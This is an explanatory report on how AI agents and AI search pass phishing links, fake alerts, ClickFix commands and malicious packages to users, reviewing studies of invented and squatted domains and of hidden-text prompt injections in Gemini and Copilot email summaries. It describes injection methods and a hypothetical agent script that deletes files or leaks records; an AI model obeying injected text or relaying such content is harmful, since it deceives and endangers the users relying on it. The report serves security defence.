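# AI agents as carriers of malicious content to the people and systems they serve

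## What does it mean for an agent to carry malicious content?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools. A chatbot without tools only returns text, whereas an agent can open web pages, download files, run commands on a computer or send email. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, which plans; the tools, which carry out actions; a perception module, which turns web pages, files and images into a form the model can use; and a memory, which holds the current conversation and often a longer-term store of documents. The model plans a step, calls a tool, takes in the result, updates the memory and repeats these steps until it finishes the task.

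An agent carries malicious content when it passes something harmful to a person or to another computer system. The part that does the harm, such as malware or a page that steals passwords, is the payload. The text or page that persuades a person to act on the payload is the lure. People and systems that receive an agent's output and rely on it are downstream of the agent. An agent can be a carrier even if no one has tampered with it, because it can hand over a malicious file while working as its designers intended.

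### The attacks involved

Most of the malicious content an agent might carry predates agents. Phishing, for example, is fraud in which a message that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a government office asks the recipient to enter a password or open a file. Microsoft describes a June 2025 campaign in which emails warned Americans of a problem with their Social Security statements. The button in the email led through a Google advertising link to a copy of the Social Security Administration's website, so hovering over the button to check its destination, as security training recommends, did not reveal the fake site.

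That copy used a technique called ClickFix, which tricks people into running a harmful command themselves. A page displays an error message or a check that the visitor is human. When the visitor clicks, the page silently copies a command to the clipboard, then presents pasting and running it as the way to fix the error or pass the check. Early versions sent people to the Windows command line, which warns anyone who pastes several lines at once. Attackers then moved to the Run box, a small Windows dialog that most people never use, and Microsoft suspects they did so because of the warnings. HC3's *ClickFix Attacks* (2024), an alert from the cybersecurity centre of the US health department, dates the first campaigns to March 2024 and explains that the technique appeals to attackers because the browser downloads nothing, so its built-in protections have nothing to block. ClickFix needs only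 convincing instructions and somebody willing to follow them. An agent's answer can supply the instructions, and an agent with access to a command line can also follow them.

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through code they install on purpose. Programmers install reusable code, called packages, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, or who publishes a package under a name close to a popular one, can reach every project that installs the package. Many packages run code during installation, so the harm can begin before anyone uses them.

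Indirect prompt injection is the one attack here that exists only because of language models. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The weakness is structural because a model receives its user's request and the text of a fetched page as one stream, with no reliable way to tell which sentences are instructions to follow and which are only data. In an example from Li and colleagues, a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé causes a personnel department's screening agent to rank the applicant higher.

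### Content that harms the agent, and agents that deliver harm

Security research on agents has mostly studied how hostile content gets an agent to misbehave. It treats the agent as the victim, which then does damage with its own access by leaking its user's files, deleting mail or spending money. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves out the person interacting with the agent, and propose also treating the agent as a weapon. They call this kind of attack agent-mediated deception, and have tested how often people notice it.

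They argue that malicious content carried by an agent should be treated separately from phishing because the recipient is in a different frame of mind. Someone who gets an unexpected email has at least some reason to wonder whether it is safe, while someone who has given an agent a job is waiting for the result and thinking about whether it is done.

The two directions often form one chain, as when hidden text on a web page makes an agent give its user the attacker's link. But either can occur alone. An injection that makes an agent forward a mailbox to an attacker harms the user without passing them any malicious content. An agent can also find a fake login page through an ordinary web search and recommend it, even though the page contains no instructions for agents. A filter that looks for injected instructions would miss that page. "Weapon" is therefore too narrow a word for the whole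 problem, because it implies that someone has first taken control of the agent.

### An example: comparing suppliers

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department asks an agent to compare three suppliers of packaging film. The agent searches the web, reads the suppliers' sites and downloads their price lists. It returns a one-page summary that recommends one supplier, along with a link to that supplier's customer portal, where the employee can log in to see negotiated prices. It also returns a spreadsheet that sets the price lists side by side and a short script that will fetch new exchange rates every month and rebuild the comparison.

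The employee reads the summary, follows the link, opens the spreadsheet and sends the script to a colleague in IT, who schedules it on a company server.

Each item can do harm. The summary might repeat a false notice that customers must install a new document viewer, and the link might lead to a page that records the employee's password. The spreadsheet might contain a malicious macro, a small program inside the file, and the script might install a malicious package. The summary and the link do harm only if a person acts on them. Once the script is on the server, it can do harm without anyone's attention, and the colleague who put it there never saw the agent's sources.

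### Four ways an agent becomes a carrier

The same bad link can reach the employee by quite different routes, and they call for different defences.

In the simplest case, an agent relays harmful content without being manipulated. Suppose an attacker copies a supplier's login page and pushes the copy up the search results, hoping to catch human visitors. The agent finds the copy and includes it in its answer to an employee. The fake page deceives the employee. In a loose sense it also fools the agent, which takes it for the real one, but nobody has altered the agent's task.

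Manipulated relay adds an injection. The page now contains hidden instructions for any agent reading it to prefer this supplier and give a particular login address. The attacker deceives the model by passing off commands as part of its job, then misleads the employee through the model's answer. The employee could inspect the same page with some care and see nothing wrong, because the decisive text is invisible to people. Agent-mediated deception, as Li and colleagues define it, is this case, because their attacker always begins by corrupting what the agent reads, remembers or uses as a tool.

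An agent can also direct people or systems to malicious content without an attacker having manipulated it. Language models sometimes produce a plausible web address or package name that the supplier or programmer has never used. Such a hallucinated name is harmless while nobody owns it, since the link is dead or the installation fails. It becomes dangerous when an attacker registers it in advance, which is known as squatting. The wrong portal link misleads the employee, and the attacker's page then continues the deception. The script may not involve deceiving anyone, because the installer automatically downloads whatever package is registered under the name it was given.

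Finally, the agent may produce the harmful content itself. The script might delete the old price files along with everything else in the folder, or send the company's purchase records to an outside service. The cause can be an error, something the model picked up in training or, at the extreme, an attack that the agent produces unasked. The employee is wrong to trust the output, even though no outsider may have tried to deceive anyone.

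Most real incidents can be classified by asking whether an attacker's content reached the agent before it answered and, if so, whether that content contained instructions or only false information. The second distinction is not always clear. For example, a supplier's page might carry an attacker's notice, in ordinary visible text, that the customer portal has moved to a new address. An agent that repeats the notice has changed its answer because of the attacker, but only by accepting a false statement, as a human reader might. This case belongs with unmanipulated relay because the way to catch it is to check the claim against another source, since a search for hidden commands would find nothing.

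### The chain in five steps

All four routes fit a common sequence, although some of them skip or reorder a step.

1. An attacker places content where a person or an agent is likely to come across it: a copied login page, an advertisement, an email, a package in a registry. Search engines, web hosts and registries can take it down. A supplier can also register the addresses that people and models are likely to guess.

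2. The agent fetches the content, or invents a name that leads to it. The company can restrict the agent to approved sites and packages, or have software compare each link with a list of known malicious pages. It can also set a cool-down period, a minimum age that a package release must reach before anyone may install it, so that others have time to discover a bad one.

3. The agent transforms what it has: it summarises a page, merges price lists into a new file, turns a page of documentation into code. What helps here is keeping track. Provenance is a record of where content came from and what has happened to it since. A taint label is a tag that marks data as untrusted and stays with everything derived from it. Operating systems have a simpler version, origin marking, which they attach to downloaded files to trigger a warning when somebody opens them.

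4. A person or a system accepts the result by clicking, opening, installing or running it. A warning may interrupt at this point, or a second person may review the item. The company can also keep it in quarantine, where it can do no harm until somebody has checked and released it.

5. The payload acts. A password manager that fills in a password only at the genuine address will leave the fake portal's form empty. An account with few permissions limits what malware can reach, and antivirus software may recognise the malware. ClickFix weakens this last line of defence, because the command arrives as something the user chose to run.

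An agent differs most from a mail server or a browser in the third step, transformation, because those systems pass content along mostly unchanged. A forwarded phishing email still shows its odd sender and clumsy wording, but an agent's summary drops both and reads like everything else the agent writes. Transformation can also disarm a payload. If the agent copies only the prices from a spreadsheet into a new one, it leaves a malicious macro behind. Whether an agent makes content more or less dangerous therefore depends on what it copies and what it rewrites.

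For the fourth step, there is a rough measure of how readily people accept what they receive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that workers use 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. This is only weak evidence about security, because a careful employee may check a link without editing the paragraph around it. But it does suggest that few outputs are reworked enough for someone to notice a problem by accident.

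The steps and their order depend on the route. When the agent produces the harm itself, there is no first step, so a search engine or registry has nothing to remove. An attacker may register a hallucinated name long before the agent produces it or shortly afterwards, so a link that was dead when the agent checked it can be live when the employee clicks.

### How many people use agents in this way

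Surveys find that a small but no longer negligible minority of people use agents, though definitions of use vary. The narrowest figure comes from Ipsos (2026), which polled Americans for Epoch AI in March. Of 1,032 adults who had used an AI service in the past week, 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. That is roughly 5% of all adults, if everyone who had used no AI that week is counted as a non-user. Looser forms of delegation were much more common. In the same group, 48% had let an AI search the web for them, and 27% had used AI inside another application, such as Copilot in Word or Gemini in Gmail. The 27% is the nearest available figure for agents that read mail, but it is a rough proxy because it combines mail with documents and reading with drafting.

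A larger US survey from June had similar results. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 8% of 7,675 adults used agentic AI, while 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. No more than about one in eight would hand over any single task, and 11% would let an agent buy groceries. The survey's publisher, the public relations firm Channel V Media, sells help with appearing in AI answers, so it benefits from the higher figure.

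International figures are higher. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets and found that 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months, and 10% had used agents to buy products for them. In a group of eight markets that includes India, mainland China and Brazil, 24% had used autonomous AI. EY's examples of autonomy include self-driving taxis, so neither the 16% nor the 24% counts only people who use language-model agents. In several of the large markets, the sample represents only people who are online.

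All of these numbers may already be low. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. AI search summaries, one form of relay, reach far more people than shopping agents do. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults read them. The software behind these summaries already fetches and transforms pages, even if it never buys anything.

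Most people say they would keep the final decision for themselves. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 68% of respondents would not let AI act without specific approval. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that in October only 7% of Australians would let an agent make a purchase unsupervised, and half would not let it do any of ten common tasks without checking first. This approval comes at the fourth step of the chain, after the agent has chosen and rewritten the sources. The employee who approves the supplier's login link is judging the agent's account of it, and may have little other information.

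## How often do agents give people dangerous links?

In the most realistic recent test, about one answer in 60 contained a malicious link. Netcraft, a company that finds phishing sites and gets them taken down, asked four popular AI search products in June 2026 how to reach the websites of large banks and shops, and published the results in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*. Figures from other studies range from below 1% to about 40%, mostly because the studies asked different questions and counted different things.

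These links reach answers by two of the routes described earlier. The model may invent an address whose domain nobody has registered, which leaves an attacker free to register it. Or an AI search product may retrieve a hostile page among its search results and pass it to a model, which may cite it in the answer.

### Invented addresses

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025) was an early measurement of invented addresses. The company asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using the words a customer might use after losing a bookmark. The answers contained 131 different hostnames (full site names, including any prefix such as "login") on 97 domains. The right brand owned 64 of these domains. Of the other 33 (34%), 28 were unregistered, inactive or parked (registered, but showing only a placeholder page), and 5 belonged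 to unrelated, legitimate businesses.

Netcraft's test counted each domain once, however often it came up, so it does not support the company's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand does not own. If a model gives a bank's real address 99 times and an invented one once, half the domains on the list are wrong but only 1% of the answers are. None of the 33 wrong domains was malicious at the time. Credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, probably because they appear less often in training data. A supplier of packaging film probably appears even less often.

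*Phantom Squatting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is a much larger study. The researchers built an agent that studied 913 brands and wrote realistic questions about their portals and developer services. They sent 685,339 queries to two small, cheap models, released in April and June 2025, at three levels of randomness. They collected every web address in the answers, checked which ones existed, and looked for signs of malicious activity on those. The models produced about 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455 did not exist and 13,229 were malicious.

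The 809,455 nonexistent addresses are published as 37.28% of the total, which implies that the total was nearer 2.17 million than 2.1 million. Another 13,229 addresses, or 0.61%, were malicious. A nonexistent address does no harm until an attacker registers it, but someone who clicks on a malicious one is in danger immediately. About two-thirds of the malicious addresses led to malware, 16% to phishing pages, and most of the rest to nuisance software such as adware.

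The 37% figure is much too high even as a measure of attackers' opportunity. About half of the nonexistent addresses were missing pages on a real company's site, and Unit 42 classed another 39.5% as invented subdomains, meaning a prefix such as "billing" in front of a domain someone already owns. An attacker cannot register either kind. Only 10.8% of the nonexistent addresses, or about 4% of all the addresses the models produced, used an unregistered domain.

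This breakdown seems inconsistent with the study's other headline figure, about 250,000 domains still open to registration. The 10.8% comes to roughly 87,600 addresses, which cannot contain 250,000 different domains. In several of the case studies, the model had put an invented prefix in front of an unregistered domain, and the researchers may have counted these as subdomain errors. If so, the 250,000 could be right and the 10.8% too low.

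The choice of queries limits what both the 37% and the 0.61% can show. The researchers designed their prompts to exploit known weaknesses, including a model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, which most customers would not look for. The researchers also discarded any answer without an address, so a model that invented an address one time in ten and gave no address the other nine would score as badly as one that always invented one. They counted distinct addresses, so a correct address counted only once even if the models gave it thousands of times.

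The rate of nonexistent addresses also depended heavily on the model and its randomness setting. It was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other, and it rose from about 33% at the middle setting to 43% at the most random. The rate of malicious addresses barely changed. Neither rate is a good estimate for the much stronger models people now use.

### Did attackers register the names that models invented?

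Attackers have registered some of the domains that models made up. On 8 March 2026, even at the most predictable setting, the two models produced 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. Unit 42 put the domain on a watch list. On 31 March, 23 days later, an attacker registered it and set up a fake shop that collected card details, identity documents and one-time passwords. Another postal domain was registered 51 days after it was predicted, and its site offered a malicious Android app.

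These cases show that models can predict the names criminals will choose, but not that the criminals got the names from a model or that any victim arrived through an AI answer. Unit 42 treats the postal attacker's use of an AI coding assistant to build the fake shop as evidence of a closed loop, but the attacker could have built the site with AI without asking AI to name it. A simpler explanation is that people and models may guess the same obvious names. For example, an attacker registered the domain for a fake site of a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the researchers' models produced the same name.

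The study also describes only six successes, including the bank, compared with a watch list of about 250,000 domains, though it presents them as examples and not as a full count.

Both firms sell protection against these attacks. Palo Alto Networks sells web filtering, and Netcraft sells monitoring and takedowns. Netcraft argues that a brand should pay for these services instead of trying to register every possible variation of its name, which it cannot do. The argument about variations is sensible, and the raw counts are useful, but both firms chose the most alarming reading of their numbers.

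An invented address can do damage even if no person reads it. An agent may visit it directly, and a coding agent may write it into a program, much as it may request a package that does not exist.

### Hostile pages in search results

An agent that can search has less need to guess links, but it may find a malicious page. In an example from the 2025 report, a user asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, and the top link led to a fake page hosted on Google's free website service.

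For its 2026 test, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as how to access an account with a given brand online. It collected 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. About 58 of the links (0.28%) were malicious, and they appeared in about 49 answers (1.7%). Perplexity returned the most. In one case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. In another, an AI search product recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

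Netcraft sees a shift since 2025 from invented domains to working attack pages. Some of that shift comes from the tests themselves, because the earlier one used models that could not browse and the later one used products that search the web. Models with search tools can still invent addresses. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 60% of the links from two open-source AI search tools were unreliable, and attributed this to invented addresses.

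*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rates in tests of seven AI search products. The researchers started with about 24,000 suspect addresses from three public lists of malicious sites (PhishTank, ThreatBook and LevelBlue). Most were dead or unsuitable. They confirmed that 325 were live and harmful, and picked 100 of those at random. They had a model extract five keywords from each site and turn them into a natural question, which produced 100 keyword queries and 100 questions. They also tried pasting in addresses directly.

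Luo and colleagues distinguish three ways a malicious link can appear: in the answer with no warning, in the answer with a warning, or only in a list of sources that the user has to open. For the keyword queries, Grok gave a malicious link in the answer without a warning 41 times out of 100. TextCortex did so 34 times and Kimi 32 times. When all three categories are counted, every product except Copilot included a malicious link in more than 39% of its responses.

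Natural-language questions were safer than keywords on most products. ChatGPT Search gave 60 entirely clean answers out of 100, up from 39, while the Chinese products Kimi and Doubao got worse. Pasting in an address was riskier, because a product told to read a page tends to do so and report its contents. When the researchers asked Grok directly about 49 malicious links that it had previously included only in its source list, it put 48 of them in its answers.

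AI search products varied widely in how often they cited the malicious pages they retrieved. ChatGPT Search retrieved more malicious pages than most of its rivals but cited only 13% of them in its answers, while Perplexity Pro cited 71% of those it retrieved. A product can therefore become safer by choosing its citations more carefully, even if its search engine doesn't improve.

The gap between 41% and 1.7% comes mostly from how the questions were chosen. Luo and colleagues started with live malicious sites and wrote queries to match them, so there was nearly always a hostile page to find. The 2026 test started with well-known brands, whose genuine login pages are easy to find. The 1.7% is therefore a better estimate of the risk to someone looking for a large bank, while the higher figures are closer to the risk when an attacker has already published a page on the exact topic of the question.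 Both the products and the attacks have also changed since Luo's team collected its data in late 2024 and early 2025.

*SafeSearch* (2025) inserted an unreliable page, written by a language model, into otherwise genuine search results. The worst of 17 models gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of attacks in one setting. Because the test always supplied a bad page, it shows what can happen once a bad page is in the results, but doesn't measure how often agents retrieve one.

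### Is ordinary search any safer?

The available comparisons favour AI search, though neither is entirely fair. Luo and colleagues ran 40 new queries through the seven AI products and through Google and Bing with safe search switched on. Both search engines returned malicious links for more queries than any of the AI products did. But the researchers had already reported the malicious addresses from their earlier tests to the AI companies, and they say the products became safer than ordinary search after those reports. They also note that most malicious sites are designed to rank well in ordinary search.

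In the larger comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 pages that had reached Google's top 50 results through deceptive tricks, such as stuffing a page with popular search terms or showing Google's crawler different content from what visitors see. They ran the queries that had returned these pages on nine AI search tools, three times each. The tools kept 99.78% of the pages out of their final answers. Most of the filtering happened during retrieval, when the manipulated pages did not appear among the results.

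That figure makes AI search look better than it is, because the sample included only pages that had already got past Google. Google was therefore bound to score zero, and pages that got past only AI search were excluded. AI search tools usually reword a query before searching. In a follow-up test, the researchers sent the reworded queries to Google, and 98% of them no longer brought up the manipulated page. With slightly different wording, Google would have looked almost as resilient as the AI tools.

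ChatGPT got its perfect score by not searching at all for 76% of the queries, usually because it mistook a string of keywords for a statement. The tests also used old models, GPT-4o mini for ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 for Gemini. The results suggest that old search spam works poorly on AI search, but that conclusion doesn't extend to new spam written specifically for AI search.

### Pages written for AI search

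Companies already pay to appear in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation after the search engine optimisation that websites have used for decades. Most of it is ordinary marketing, but an attacker can use the same methods to get an AI to cite a fake shop or support page.

Chen and colleagues built 450 test sites, 50 in each of nine styles of writing and layout, to find out what works. Each site promoted a made-up brand of the same kind of product. Short paragraphs did best on most of the tools. Filling a page with the reworded queries that an AI tool was likely to send roughly doubled its exposure on five tools, compared with a plain page. However, the researchers told the tools to search only the test sites, to avoid polluting real results. The experiment therefore shows which style does best when all the pages are manipulated, but not how often such a page would displace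 a genuine one. Netcraft nevertheless cites it as evidence that AI search fails to catch content written for it.

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from the open web in China. The researchers paid a marketing service to promote a company that did not exist, then used the accounts that published the articles to trace the network behind them. They found 3,755 linked accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 they studied closely had published about 466,000 promotional articles, many of them rankings with the client at the top. In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants for product recommendations in categories that the network was targeting. Of the retrievable pages that the assistants cited, 4.5% came from known network accounts. Including any page that mentions the client raises the network's estimated share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine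 coverage.

This network advertised ordinary goods and services, and the study found no malware. But it shows that a paid operation can get its pages cited regularly using accounts that almost nobody follows (a median of nine followers on the main platform). In February 2026, a technology journalist needed only a single page on his own website to get several major search engines to present him as the best in his profession at eating hot dogs.

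Planting fake customer-service numbers is an obvious tactic for criminals, because callers who think they have reached their bank may read out their card details. Tang and colleagues found a separate operation on the same platforms whose accounts mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They excluded those accounts from their study, so it doesn't measure how often assistants repeated the numbers.

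An attacker can also target a subject that few genuine pages cover. Luo and colleagues created a website about a fictional topic and, three weeks later, a rival site labelled as the official one, with a warning against the original. When they asked about the topic on Perplexity using eight models, every model accepted the rival site as the official source and attached a warning to the original. The false claim was enough, without any hidden instructions, because no well-known source contradicted it.

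### Checking links before showing them

An agent could check each link before giving it to the user. The quickest check is to look up the address in a list of known malicious sites, but new sites are not on any list. Unit 42 saw newly registered domains start serving malicious content within hours, and the postal attacker had the fake shop ready before registering the domain. Some sites also show harmless content to automated checkers and the attack only to human visitors.

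A more thorough check examines the page itself. Luo and colleagues built an agent that reviews an answer, tests its links and adds warnings or safer alternatives. They tried it on 46 answers that contained malicious links without a warning. With a written instruction to look for risks but no link checker, the agent fixed 17. Adding a language model that reads each page's code raised this to 36. In the *SafeSearch* tests, reminding a model to be careful also did not reliably help.

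The paper reports that its defence loses about 10.7% of the available information. That figure is probably the share of harmless links that its detector wrongly flagged, which was 13 of 121 in the test set. The detector caught 67 of the 83 malicious links. A simpler detector, which judged only features of the address, caught all 83 but also wrongly flagged about 83 harmless links, so it would have put warnings on about two-thirds of the harmless links.

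False alarms seem likely to be a bigger problem in everyday use, where malicious links are much rarer than in the detector test. In the 2026 test, 0.28% of links were malicious. At that rate, 10,000 links would include 28 malicious ones, and the better detector would catch about 23 of them. If it made mistakes at the same rate as in the detector test, it would also flag about 1,070 harmless links, or 47 for every malicious link it caught. The true number may be lower, because the harmless links in the detector test came from answers that also contained malicious ones and may have been unusually hard to judge. But with that many false warnings, users would soon ignore them, and an agent that silently removed flagged links would lose about one harmless link in ten.

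Login pages are easier to protect, because the correct address rarely changes. Netcraft suggests that brands advise customers to save the right link. Similarly, a company could give its agents a list of the supplier portals its staff use and have them provide only login addresses from that list. The list would not help with suppliers the company has never dealt with, which are the ones employees are most likely to ask about.

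## How can a summary or answer become a lure?

A summary becomes a lure when an agent repeats an attacker's words as if they were its own. A false warning or a wrong invoice amount can be enough, even without a malicious link. Researchers have shown since at least 2024 that text hidden in an email or web page can make an assistant do this, but there is little sign so far that criminals use the method on readers. The confirmed infections come from a simpler trick, in which attackers publish a harmful guide as a ChatGPT, Grok or Claude page and then promote it to people searching for help.

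### Text that only the model reads

Emails and web pages use HTML, a code that tells a mail program or browser what to display and how. A sender can hide a sentence by making it white on a white background, shrinking it to zero size or placing it off the edge of the screen. The reader can't see it, but a summariser that works from the underlying code still processes it. If the sentence is an instruction, the summariser may follow it.

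The hidden text in an email can be nearly as long as the visible text. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a test email from the security company Forcepoint in which the recipient saw 537 characters and the model received 1,009. The only visible trace of the other 472 was extra space above the sign-off.

Email filters that look for malicious links and attachments can miss such a message because it may contain neither. The hidden text can ask the assistant in plain English to add a notice to the summary with a phone number to call. The reader first sees the notice in the assistant's summary, after the email has passed the filter.

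A security warning at the bottom of a stranger's email looks odd, but when an assistant repeats it in a summary panel, the warning has no visible sender and appears in the assistant's usual layout. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, a report on Microsoft's assistant by the security company Permiso, argues that users have learned to distrust emails but not the summary panel. Permiso did not test this on users.

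### Fake security alerts in email summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published that July, describes a demonstration that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The researcher hid an instruction in an email and formatted it to look as if it came from an administrator. The instruction told Gemini, Google's assistant, to end its summary with a warning that the reader's Gmail password was no longer safe, and to give a phone number.

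Anyone who opened the email saw nothing unusual. When they clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added the warning to the summary word for word, where it looked like a notice from Google. In a real attack, a criminal would have answered the phone and could have asked for the password. Figueroa rated the risk as moderate because an attacker can send such emails in bulk, but each recipient still has to request a summary and act on it.

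A journalist then repeated the trick, also as a test, with a link to an active phishing site instead of the phone number, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*. Google said it had no evidence of real attacks using the method and was still deploying some of its defences, Tom's Guide reported. Google had published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) about four weeks before the demonstration, so the defences in place by then did not stop it.

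The protections that Google listed after the report include removing suspicious links from Gemini's summaries, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). That would help against the journalist's version of the attack but not against one that uses a phone number. Google now tells Workspace users that Gemini may warn them about malicious content, refuse to answer, or leave that content out and use the rest.

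Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google keeps these defences up to date. Its staff and outside researchers look for new attacks, software generates variations of each one, and Google uses the variations to retrain and test its detectors. Google also trains Gemini to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Gavish reports that attacks succeed less often as a result, but gives no rate, and says that no one solves indirect prompt injection once and for all.

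Permiso's tests show why a single success rate might mislead. In early 2026 the company tried similar attacks in three places where Microsoft's Copilot summarises email. Outlook's Summarize button refused when the injection was obvious, but was less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's text at the end. An employee who gets a refusal in Outlook may try Teams instead, since both tools are called Copilot.

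In some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link. Clicking the link would have sent that content to the attacker, who could therefore use the same summary to steal company information as well as deceive the reader. Permiso gives no success rates for these attacks.

Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March. GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists exploitation as "none" in an assessment dated 16 March. Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill that the most interesting result was how much more convincing the text looked inside the assistant (*AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, 2026).

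### Harmful instructions and false facts

A fake alert still has to send the reader to a website or a phone line. CloudSEK, a security company, removed that step by using hidden text to put ClickFix instructions in the summary itself. Its researchers built a web page with a few harmless paragraphs about medical research, then added invisible text that repeated the instructions dozens of times and included a separate order to ignore everything else on the page. The resulting summary contained instructions to open the Windows Run box and paste in a command to resolve an issue.

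The command was harmless, and the test involved no victims or ransomware. CloudSEK names only one commercial product it tested, Sider.ai, and reports the same result with a browser extension it built itself. It says it also tried other tools, including email clients, but does not name them.

The attack worked in "the majority" of tests, but CloudSEK doesn't say how many tests it ran. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* describes the method as not always effective, because some summaries mixed the instructions with the page's real content. Those summaries still told the reader to run the command, so an attacker might count them as successes. CloudSEK predicts that better wording could bring the share of summaries containing only the instructions close to 100%. It doesn't report testing the repetition on its own, so the order to ignore the rest of the page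 may account for most of the effect.

Forcepoint's test was more carefully measured but narrower. Gibney ran one email through a summariser built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, ten times with the hidden text and ten times without it. He set the criteria for success in advance. With the hidden text, all ten summaries gave a false date and an invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real figure. None gave the real deadline or mentioned that the email contained conflicting information.

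Ten successes in ten runs do not show that the attack always works, because Gibney set the model's randomness to zero, which made the runs close to one run repeated. The summariser also had no defences, by design. An isolated laboratory system with invented data cannot show that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, although ReversingLabs reports Gibney as saying that the test proves it does.

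The test does reveal a gap in one of Figueroa's suggested defences, which is to scan summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, because a wrong invoice amount contains none of these. But anyone who opened Gibney's email would have seen the right amount, so the trick works only on people who rely on the summary alone, such as an employee who pays a packaging supplier from a list of summarised invoices.

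### Have criminals used hidden text on readers?

In 2026 several security teams looked for hidden instructions in real emails and web pages. They found plenty of hidden text, but very little of it seems intended to deceive the reader of a summary.

Microsoft (2026) searched customers' email for a set of invisible characters that mirror the ordinary alphabet, so they can spell out whole sentences that people cannot see. On 9 February the number of matching messages jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. When the researchers examined a sample, they found a phishing campaign offering business loans and no instructions to AI. The senders had inserted single invisible characters into words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. AI security research made these characters famous as a way to hide text from people, but the senders used them to hide words from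 software while people could still read them. Microsoft's search covered only these characters, so it would not have found white or zero-size text.

Some real phishing emails contain instructions for AI. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all of those seen by their email security company, Sublime, are meant to make AI security scanners classify the message as safe. In one campaign, the emails contained an ordinary phishing link, then a long blank space, then a block of text made to look like data from the recipient's browser, apparently to distract a scanner from the link. If this works, the scanner lets the email through and the recipient gets a conventional phishing message.

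Google looked for injections on the open web, using an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. It searched for typical phrases, had Gemini sort the results and then checked them by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, or efforts by businesses to make assistants recommend them. Some site owners wanted to help their readers and had told assistants what to include in a summary. Google considers those instructions harmless, but notes that the same method could be used to add false information or send readers to another site.

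The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not publish the underlying counts, and the examples it describes are crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases will miss new ones. Unit 42 has also seen hidden prompts on live websites, including one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

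Marketing is therefore the closest thing to manipulated summaries in real use, because its instructions aim to change what a reader sees. Google found these instructions on web pages but did not measure how many assistants followed them. For email, Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a generative AI security project at the non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that he had not seen evidence of routine, large-scale attacks.

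### Removing hidden text

Hidden text is easier to detect than malicious intent. Wilson suggests that a defender first ask why an email contains so much text that its recipient cannot see, and then whether any of it is an attack. A summariser can then work only from what the recipient would see. Microsoft's email filter already does something similar. It can take a picture of a message and read the words in the picture.

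Such checks need care because hidden characters can have innocent uses. The first version of Microsoft's search kept flagging emails that contained the emoji flags of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same invisible characters.

Removing hidden text also leaves in place any text that is technically visible. In Sublime's example, the fake browser data was in small grey letters far below the message, where few people would scroll. A picture of the whole email would still include it.

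### A shared conversation that infected a Mac

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress traced a real infection to an AI answer. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes how a Mac user searched Google for how to clear disk space. Links to two conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, appeared near the top of the results, and both led to the assistants' real websites. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, read its numbered steps and pasted a command into Terminal, the Mac's command line.

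The command installed AMOS, a program that steals data. It asked for the user's password and used it to take full control of the computer. AMOS is designed to collect saved passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets, and to replace two wallet apps with fakes that ask for the owner's recovery phrase. The Mac gave no warning because its built-in check on new software does not inspect commands users paste into Terminal.

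Huntress got the same poisoned results with several similar searches, so this was a deliberate campaign. Its report documents only one victim, and it is unknown how many people followed the instructions.

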